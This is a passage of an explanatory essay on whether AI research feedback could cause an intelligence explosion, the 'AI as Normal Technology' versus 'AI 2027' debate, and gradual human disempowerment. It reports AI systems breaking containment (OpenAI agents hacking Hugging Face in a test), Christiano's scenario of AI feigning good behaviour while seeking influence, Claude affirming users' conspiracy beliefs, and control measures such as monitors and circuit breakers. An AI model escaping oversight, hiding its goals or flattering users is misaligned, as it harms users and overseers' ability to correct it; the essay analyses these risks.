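He chose these inputs to illustrate the model, so the dates are not forecasts. In the row for a feedback strength of 3, R starts at 0.75, rises to 1.06 as the company gets better at using what its AI discovers, and falls below 1 again well before AGI because research has become harder. Even at the peak R of 1.06, with half a year per cycle, an extra gain would take about six years to double. Few people would notice anything unusual, yet AGI arrives 11 years earlier than without feedback.

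Companies also learn from one another. Suppose each improvement at either of two rival companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Each company's own R is 0.7, but their combined R is 1.1. A regulator who examined them separately would conclude that neither was near the threshold.

### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measurements of how much research their AI systems do (Chan et al.; Cunningham et al.).

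| What the company measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | A few percent in January 2025, over 80 percent in May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | 1 percent in March 2026, 26 percent in August |
| Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about eightfold between 2024 and spring 2026 |
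| Share of OpenAI's research computing power that runs AI coding systems | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimate of their productivity gain | About fourfold |

These figures are good evidence that AI has changed how the companies work, but they don't measure how fast AI itself is improving. An engineer can add eight times as many lines of code without making eight times as many discoveries. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 study, Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced software developers less productive. A later survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff.

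AI systems are also better at some parts of research than others. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better choices than the company's human researchers in 64 percent of the research decisions Anthropic compared, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

Chan and colleagues describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady, which suggests that a fourfold gain in productivity, if real, has not made AI improve four times as fast. One exception is the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, which used to double every seven months but has doubled about every three months since 2024. This speedup began when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code, so automated research is unlikely to have started it.

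Outsiders could easily miss a doubling in the speed of AI software progress. Published estimates of yearly gains in AI software efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because they cover different stages of development and model sizes. Steady tenfold growth is about twice as fast as threefold growth, which is itself well above the lowest estimate, so the uncertainty is at least as large as the doubling outsiders would be trying to detect.

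### How close is the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues use some of these figures to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They ask whether better software would make further improvement faster with no additional people or chips. Unlike r, this test can apply before AI has taken over all the research. It multiplies three quantities:

- how much software improves when research effort grows
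- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves

If the product of the three quantities is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. The first is estimated at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seemed to be tripling each year, and the third at about 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

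Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, there was little evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If engineers are now four times as productive, each point has raised their productivity by about 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for AI progress to run away, although it seems to be getting stronger.

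Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference. If the first quantity were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent and the loop would already have crossed it. That substitution is rough because their estimate counts only researchers, while the first quantity here also includes computing power. Other assumptions weaken the loop. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If researchers also account for a third of total research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity adds only about 3 percent per point.

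In an informal note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation very loose and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. That seems right. The evidence suggests that AI progress is not yet running away, but it is much too weak to establish a safe margin.

### From fast progress to lost control

An intelligence explosion would not by itself take control away from anyone, because the software would still run on chips in buildings that people own. Chan and colleagues describe three ways people could lose control anyway.

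AI progress could become too fast for the institutions that are supposed to manage it. If AI improved ten times as fast as it does now, it would make 20 years' worth of progress at today's rate while a law that took two years was being passed. The danger would be greatest where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. In computer security, both attack and defence are mostly digital, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

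Runaway AI progress is the route to catastrophe that depends most on speed, and it fits the Feedback account well. It also assumes that better software would quickly become dangerous outside the laboratory. But AI may become superhuman at mathematics and programming long before it does at everything else, and new technologies would still need experiments, materials and factories. AI could also speed up safety research. How much time people had would therefore depend partly on which abilities arrived first.

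People could also lose the ability to oversee AI. As they do less of the research, they have fewer chances to spot mistakes and less of the expertise to recognise them. Nobody has found a reliable way to have AI systems check one another, and recent systems have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, could pass those goals on to the successors it helps build. It could also break out of the computers meant to contain it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. Ord adds that larger jumps between models would leave people fewer chances to learn from the failures of moderately capable ones.

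A company that handed its research over to AI could lose the expertise to check the work even if progress continued at an ordinary pace, though an intelligence explosion would make this worse. Without an explosion, the company's own decision to delegate would cause the loss of control, which fits the human-choice account. The worst outcomes also require the system to have harmful goals, hide them from its developers, and be capable enough to resist being shut down.

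Finally, a small group of people could use AI to escape everyone else's control. Governments, companies and courts can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the others. A country with a modest lead in AI might turn it into a decisive military advantage, and rivals who expected that might attack first, for much the same reason as in Schelling's model of surprise attack. Within a country, leaders who could automate the work of officials and soldiers would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

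The feedback would increase the power of whoever was ahead, but people would still decide how to use that power. The spread of AI to competitors offers some protection. Models that anyone can download were recently about four months behind the best private ones. But if that delay stayed the same while progress became ten times as fast, the gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

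## Would fast AI progress cause equally fast change in society?

Even if AI improved ten times as fast as it does now, hospitals, courts and factories would not necessarily change ten times as fast. Somebody has to turn each advance into a product, and other people have to buy it, learn to use it and rearrange their work around it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University gave the fullest Human-choice account of AI on this point in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did.

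Their main opponents are Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors, who published the scenario *AI 2027* the same month. In it, AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The two groups have debated many times since. They disagree partly about what will happen in the laboratory, but mostly about what will happen outside it.

### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, building applications and adopting them. They also divide adoption itself, because individuals can start using a product long before organisations and laws adjust to it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan gives an example of each stage and explains why it takes time.

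| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around the same few ideas |
| Building applications | An AI code editor | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

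Progress at the early stages also depends on experience from the later ones. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that Narayanan and Kapoor checked in draft, AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. Better software let the cars drive in more conditions, which produced more data for improving the software. This positive feedback is slow because each cycle includes cautious trials on real roads. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and will now have to learn by doing, as the cars did.

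*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that today's AI learns inefficiently from data, and that this could improve along with AI's other abilities. This is a fair point about learning, but a teenager has already spent sixteen years watching the physical world. A car company also has to show that its software is safe in rare situations, which takes a great deal of driving however quickly the software learned.

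Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) extend the argument to AI that improves itself in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They say many limits on AI's power, such as laws, tacit knowledge and the time experiments take, lie outside the software, so better software cannot remove them. If this is right, the returns to research effort matter much less than they do in the Feedback account.

### Control without outthinking the machine

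Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the common assumption that nobody could control a machine much cleverer than its owners. They argue that control depends on the machine's power, meaning its ability to change the world, and that intelligence alone does not supply that power. An organisation decides which accounts, machines and records an AI system can reach. For example, a company could let AI prepare its payments but require a separate system to release the money.

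*Lab vs. Life* lists the methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose for controlling AI. Developers can test a system before release, monitor it in use, give it only the access its job requires, and build in circuit breakers that stop it when it exceeds set limits. They can also have simpler, more trusted AI systems monitor the more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon start approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking the results.

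They also expect the market to help, since an AI system that keeps making mistakes is bad for business. That seems right for frequent, visible mistakes, but much less convincing for a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people, particularly if a company thinks that stopping to prevent it would let a competitor get ahead. *AI 2027* accepts that these controls can work on weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Nobody has tested that prediction on a system far more capable than its supervisors.

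### What happened when factories got electricity

Electrification is the standard example of slow adoption. The first central power stations opened around 1880, yet in 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light. The economic historian David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He was adapting economist Robert Solow's remark about computers, which BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* also quotes.

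A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned a long overhead shaft. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand near it, and the shaft kept turning even if only a few machines were in use. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, so they gained little.

The bigger gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own small motor. Workers could then stop one machine without affecting the others, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this often required a new building, a new layout and new training, so an owner whose steam engine still ran well had little reason to pay for it.

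*New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's research, reports that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. It took roughly forty years from the start of the electrical age for them to supply more than half. Productivity growth then rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David found that the rise was linked to the spread of small motors. The link doesn't prove that motors caused all of the rise. Kishtainy (2025) points out in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that many things affect growth in the short term, including weak demand.

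The comparison with AI is imperfect. Companies don't have to rebuild their offices to use a chatbot, and a developer can send a new model to millions of customers overnight. AI could also help managers plan a reorganisation, which an electric motor could not. Electrification is good evidence that a very useful technology can take forty years to produce large benefits, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will take that long.

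### Access, use and dependence

People who say AI is spreading fast and people who say it is spreading slowly often measure different things, such as access, use and dependence. Access means a person could use an AI system today. Use covers how often they do so and for what. Dependence means their work would stop, or get much worse, if the system failed.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that enthusiasts treat access to AI as adoption. Their opponents mostly cite how many people have used AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly cite how little those people use it.

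| Group | What the survey or company measured | Result | Cited by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, August 2024 | Used generative AI | 40% | Narayanan |
| American workers, August 2024 | Share of working hours in which they used it | 0.5–3.5% | Narayanan |
| ChatGPT users, up to mid-2025 | Used a "thinking" model on a given day | Under 1% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Doctors, 2024 | Asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis | About 12% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
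| Doctors, around 2024 | Used ChatGPT for clinical decisions | 76% | AI Futures Project |
| Legal professionals, 2024 | Used AI | 79%, up from 19% a year earlier | AI Futures Project |
| Government employees, 2025 | Used AI daily or several times a week | 51% | AI Futures Project |

The two figures for doctors can't both describe ordinary practice. They show how much survey results depend on the respondents and the wording. A doctor who once typed a question into ChatGPT might count as a user in one survey but not the other.

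The estimate of working hours came with an estimated productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Dividing the gain by the share of hours gives 25 percent at both ends of the range, so the calculation assumes that AI makes each hour in which it is used a quarter more productive. If workers used AI in 20 percent of their hours with the same benefit, overall productivity would rise by 5 percent, which would be valuable but not unprecedented.

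Hours of use are a poor measure of influence, though. As AI Futures Project notes, Amazon has changed how people shop even though they spend only a few minutes a week on it. An official could take a major policy from a chatbot in a single session. Journalists suspected this had happened with the tariffs the United States announced in April 2025, because several AI models suggested a formula similar to the one used. The government denied it, and nobody has proved it.

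Most of these figures are also old for such a fast-moving field. The clearest sign of faster adoption since then comes from the AI companies. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, which probably depends on it already and reached that point in about 16 months rather than forty years. But software engineers at an AI company are among the people most likely to adopt AI quickly, so this is weak evidence about how fast hospitals or courts will adopt it.

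Even if many people use AI, output may not rise much. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't holding it back. In competitive fields, the gains can also cancel out. If lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write longer filings, the court doesn't reach its decision any sooner.

Jobs can survive for similar reasons. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly do better within five years. But official projections show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill. One possible explanation is that a job is more than a list of tasks. Radiology is only one profession, though, and Narayanan acknowledges that the internet eliminated much of the work in some occupations while assisting most others.

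Slow change would not guarantee a fair result either. Koçak and colleagues also compared Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the labour market will correct itself without government action and whether the gains will go to a few people, and both questions would remain even if the change took thirty years.

### Where a few users are enough

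Average adoption rates matter much less if a small group can change the world for everyone else. AI Futures Project argues that the speed of change depends on the boldest users and hardly at all on the cautious majority. The *AI 2027* scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the companies face few of the usual barriers to adoption. Their staff already know how to use AI, and they can use a new AI research assistant without a regulator's approval.

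The strongest reply to the adoption argument is that the feedback loop in AI research doesn't depend on customers. A company could go through several generations of models before a hospital had finished buying the first. The company would still depend on the outside world to turn its advantage into revenue or cures for diseases. AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help with that too, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape, but this is a big assumption because officials might not listen.

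Cyber attacks face even fewer barriers. The attacker needs no permission from the victim and loses little if an attempt fails. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were not serving customers, so the case fits badly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks lie mainly in deployment rather than development. They could fairly reply that this was a failure of organisational control, because OpenAI did not contain its own agents. Even so, slow adoption by the rest of society did not protect Hugging Face.

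*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that an AI system could cause a catastrophe by helping one group design and make a dangerous pathogen, even if the system didn't act on its own and no one else used it. The group would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, but these barriers don't depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI.

Slow adoption therefore protects people best from changes that need their cooperation. An employer can delay replacing its staff and a hospital can reject an unreliable diagnostic tool, but neither can delay an attack by someone else. Slow adoption is also little reason to worry less about dependence that builds up gradually, which could erode people's influence without any sudden change.

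### What the two groups agree on

The two groups published a joint statement in *Asterisk* in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed such systems within a decade, the results would not be normal at all.

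This narrows the dispute a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can build strong AGI without long experience of the real world, while Kokotajlo, Lifland and their *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen think this will more likely than not happen within ten years. At the time, their median dates were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, each at least two years later than in April.

Both groups thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that people would still do most jobs early that year. They would not have been very surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight. They also agreed that governments should watch for secret, rapid AI progress and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They forecast that AI would be unable to make scientific discoveries independently by early 2029, but this already looks doubtful, at least in mathematics.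 *AI is not normal technology* cites an OpenAI model that disproved an important geometry conjecture in 2026.

The events of 2026 challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's view more than their opponents'. In September 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps improving the systems that improve it. They conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if researchers achieved recursive self-improvement. By August 2026 AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. That is still partial automation, and their essay had predicted a gradual increase, but "nowhere close" is now hard to defend.

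They had also said in advance that a technical breakthrough alone should not make anyone doubt their view, because their view is about what happens after the breakthrough. This is consistent, since they had told readers not to treat the disappointing release of GPT-5 as support. But it means that only evidence about how AI is used and controlled can test most of their account. They plan to publish a fuller version in a book due in 2027.

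### What would settle it

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are specific enough to check. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. A tie would not refute the forecasting prediction, since that would take a clear and lasting AI lead. The critique also cites a study in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in one-to-one debates when it had personal information about them. Winning a debate is easier than getting someone to act against their own interests, so the study doesn't settle the prediction about persuasion.

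According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment considerably if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That deadline is less than three months away, and whether it is met will depend on how often an assistant can fail and still count as working.

For society as a whole, *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) suggests watching whether labour markets, education and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Adding this to the two groups' forecasts gives three dates to watch.

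| By | Would favour Narayanan and Kapoor | Would favour the *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Trained human teams still match AI at forecasting | AI has a clear and lasting lead |
| Early 2029 | AI use grows, but most work still needs people | Whole occupations lose their work within months |
| 2035 | AI still needs years of real-world trials in each new field | AI from a laboratory can do almost any job at once |

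An ordinary-looking 2028 would favour neither side, because both expected it. If strong AGI has not arrived by 2030, that will count only mildly against *AI 2027*, since even Kokotajlo's median left about a 50% chance of a later date. Its absence in 2035 would be much stronger evidence.

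## Can control over AI be lost gradually?

Several writers argue that humanity as a whole could lose control of AI by gradually coming to depend on it, the kind of loss that worried Langdon Winner. They say this could happen without an intelligence explosion or any AI system planning it. Their accounts combine the slow pace of the Human-choice account with the self-reinforcing loops of the Feedback account.

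### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes from AI to existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

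She illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves and lose basic rights. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth.

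None of these harms would end civilisation alone, but each makes the others worse. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people riot. Years of manipulation have left people too distrustful to cooperate. Governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh claims that a modest shock could cause such a collapse once society is fragile enough. Her scenario doesn't illustrate this very well, because a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too.

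Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. These connections explain how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. COVID-19 reached every continent, but most economies recovered. She allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that is not existential. Her scenario supports that version much better.

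### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without a collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot run without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without human labour. Both reasons weaken if AI replaces people.

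Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers and companies would have less reason to produce for them. AI-run businesses might also outbid people for land and energy, which would make necessities more expensive even in a booming economy.

Culture depends on people in a similar way. An idea or custom needs people to adopt it and pass it on. This limits the harm it can do, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to lose them. AI systems can write, recommend and read, so a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the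 training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The example shows that machines can pass on a cultural pattern, although this one became famous because people shared it.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers has encouraged states to fund schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated police and soldiers would remove that worry.

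Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, where people may live well but have little say, and absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs. They think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction. That step is less certain than the earlier ones, since a very rich society could feed everyone at little cost. But whoever or whatever controlled the wealth would have to choose to do so, and people would have little power to insist.

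### A government that no longer lives on wages

The tie between a government and its citizens could weaken if, for example, AI doubled output and replaced most workers in a country that taxes wages and profits at 30 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 200 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,800 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax from profits | 120 | 540 |
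| Total revenue | 300 | 600 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |

Workers used to have 420 after tax and now have 140. The government could pay them the missing 280 and still have 320 for everything else, slightly more than before, so nobody has to be poorer.

But the government now has less to gain from helping its workers. A training programme that costs 10 and raises wages by 10 percent used to bring in an extra 18 in tax. Now it brings in only 6, so it loses money. Strikes also matter less. A strike by half the workforce would once have cost the government 90 in wage tax, or 30 percent of its revenue. Now it would cost 30, or 5 percent.

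Company profits, meanwhile, supply 90 percent of the government's revenue. The companies' owners can press for looser rules on automation, and each job they automate makes the government depend on them a little more. The workers depend on a payment of 280 that the government can cut. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Redistribution solves the economic problem by making people rely on the government's goodwill at a time when the government has less reason to help them.

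The best real-world comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, makes this comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have shared enough oil money to keep most citizens out of poverty while giving them little political power. Those two countries are therefore closer to relative disempowerment.

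Norway is a good counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so it doesn't show what would happen if wages almost disappeared. But it suggests that the institutions people build beforehand can affect how a government treats its citizens once it has another source of money.

### How the losses reinforce one another

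Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may not be able to rely on one institution to correct another, for example by electing a government that restrains AI companies, because influence between institutions can run in either direction. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) describes the whole loop, starting with culture. AI changes what people value, which changes their politics, and their politicians weaken economic regulation. Companies then adopt more AI, which changes the culture further. The paper presents social media as proof that this is already happening, but it cites only one work, from 2014, for its claim that recommendation algorithms have shifted elections.

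Nobody has measured how strong such a loop is, though its strength affects which account applies. Suppose new AI systems directly remove 5 points of human influence a year, on a scale of 100, and each point lost causes another half a point of loss, a reproduction number of 0.5. With these knock-on losses, the total is about 10 points a year, so people would have no influence left after roughly a decade. The loss would soon stop if people stopped handing over more work to AI, but with a reproduction number above 1 it would continue even then.

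Gradual disempowerment can therefore happen without runaway feedback. In the milder case, feedback doubles the damage but human decisions are still its main cause, so both accounts are partly right.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow and a sudden version of this danger in his March 2019 online essay *What failure looks like*.

In the first version, civilisation goes "out with a whimper". AI is better at pursuing goals that people can measure than goals they care about. For example, a police force could reduce complaints by preventing crime, or by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. A system that learns by trial and error will use any method that lowers the number of complaints. People can correct such problems for a while, but the corrections eventually become too complicated for them to understand. Meanwhile, people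 may also be getting richer, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

In the second version, civilisation goes "out with a bang". Some AI systems come to seek influence because doing so helps them perform well in training, and they behave well for as long as that is useful. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes several systems fail at once. The failures spread, and people cannot recover because they depend on the failing systems. Christiano adds that if engineers are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized failures to serve as a warning.

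The whimper closely resembles the account Kulveit and colleagues gave six years later. The bang resembles Kasirzadeh's collapse, but makes the stronger assumption that AI systems pursue influence for themselves. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to undo such changes. Once people had delegated their work to roughly 100 billion AI workers, those workers together would be powerful enough to stop them.

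### Would people really let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only positive feedback. He calls them technologically deterministic, meaning they assume that technology develops by its own logic and determines what happens to society. In his view, people in these scenarios slide towards disaster with little resistance.

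Jedlička thinks real people would form their own view of what was happening and act on it. Those who lost jobs or independence might organise against AI, while those who made a living from it might organise to defend it. The two sides could come into serious conflict. The European Union, China and the United States would also respond differently, because their laws and institutions are very different.

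His historical cases support some of this.

- English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. These are good evidence that workers don't accept disruption passively. But Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived, and mechanisation continued.
- The printing press helped spread the Reformation and probably contributed to long religious wars. A technology that spreads gradually can therefore lead to violent conflict, but the conflict didn't stop people from printing.
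- In Britain's railway "gauge war", companies fought over how far apart the rails should be until an Act of Parliament settled the matter in 1846. Politicians determined what kind of railway the country built, but not whether it built railways. Jedlička also uses this case to show how early choices become hard to reverse, which is exactly what the gradual accounts warn about.

His main example of the power of interpretation has a similar problem. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. This is positive feedback, but to support his criticism he needs examples in which people's beliefs slow a danger down. Nuclear power, which Brown and Duguid used against Joy, would have been a better example, because public opposition held back that industry. Opponents of AI can similarly block data centres, but they have far less control over who uses the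 software.

Jedlička also overstates how much his opponents leave out. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and she discusses a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. In her account of surveillance, citizens resist and governments respond by watching them more closely. Christiano expected popular movements for reform and thought some countries might try to slow down. Kulveit and colleagues consider strikes, protests and regulation, and argue that AI would weaken all three. Strikes would achieve little against employers who could manage without the strikers, and automated police might break up protests before they grew.

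The disagreement is therefore about whether resistance would be strong and early enough. Workers have the most leverage while employers still need them. Jedlička points out that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising than those threatened in the past, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike partly over AI. Kulveit and colleagues have little evidence that AI would make later protests hopeless, but waiting to find out would be risky.

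Jedlička's best point is about differences between countries. Kulveit and colleagues say disempowerment would be global and permanent. If even one large region kept people in charge, disempowerment would not be global, and other countries could copy what worked there. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such a region would fall behind its competitors. Jedlička also expects Europe's strong social security to soften the loss of jobs. It probably would, but the tax example suggests that it could also leave people more dependent on the state.

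He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity, the arrival of AI that transforms everything. People act as if the breakthrough were already under way, and their response becomes strong enough to redirect AI development before the breakthrough happens. Predicting runaway AI could therefore prevent it. Ordinary protest or regulatory delay would count only if it changed the direction of AI development.

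Jedlička usefully points out that people can respond suddenly too. But he gives no way to tell in advance whether a response will be strong enough, and he accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He can even imagine events following the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers still cannot measure gradual disempowerment directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the idea needs a clearer formal definition and warns that people might miss small losses of control until they have already given up their authority.

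Kulveit and colleagues suggest labour's share of the economy as one measure. In American businesses outside farming, workers received 52.8 percent of the value of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. The figure was 63.9 percent in early 2000.

AI cannot explain most of that fall. The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies that the share was already down to about 56 percent in 2017, so roughly 8 of the 11 percentage points were lost before anyone used chatbots like today's. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* blames recent government policies on tax, immigration and unions for worsening a decades-old trend. The figures also don't show whether the government listened to workers less as their share fell,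 as the theory predicts.

The evidence about individuals is more direct. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

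Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed they were victims of a conspiracy. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software. Some people sent romantic messages exactly as Claude wrote them, and a few later regretted it.

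Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. If companies train their models to earn approval, they could make the models' behaviour in these conversations more common, which would please users and encourage more of the same. Moderate and severe cases also became more frequent among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed.

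The ratings are approximate. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human's rating, so the model could rate a moderate case as mild and still pass this test. The study is partly by Anthropic staff, and two of its authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study is decent evidence that some people hand their judgement to AI and like doing so, but very weak evidence that humanity is losing influence over its institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, more and more important work could stop reflecting human values.

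### Slow erosion and quick collapse

Control can be lost gradually even if the disaster that follows is sudden. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held smaller and smaller cash reserves. When one bank ran short, it could borrow from another, so nothing seemed wrong and nobody tightened the rules. Once reserves were low enough, a single shock could bring down the system.

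Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100 on some scale, and this limit falls by 5 percent a year. A shock of 25 arrives every ten years. The limit is about 60 at the first shock and 36 at the second, so the society survives both. By the third, it is about 21, and a shock of the same size causes a collapse. Vredenburgh therefore doubts that people can rely on an early accident to warn them. Central banks now run stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, but nobody has an equivalent for a society's dependence on AI.

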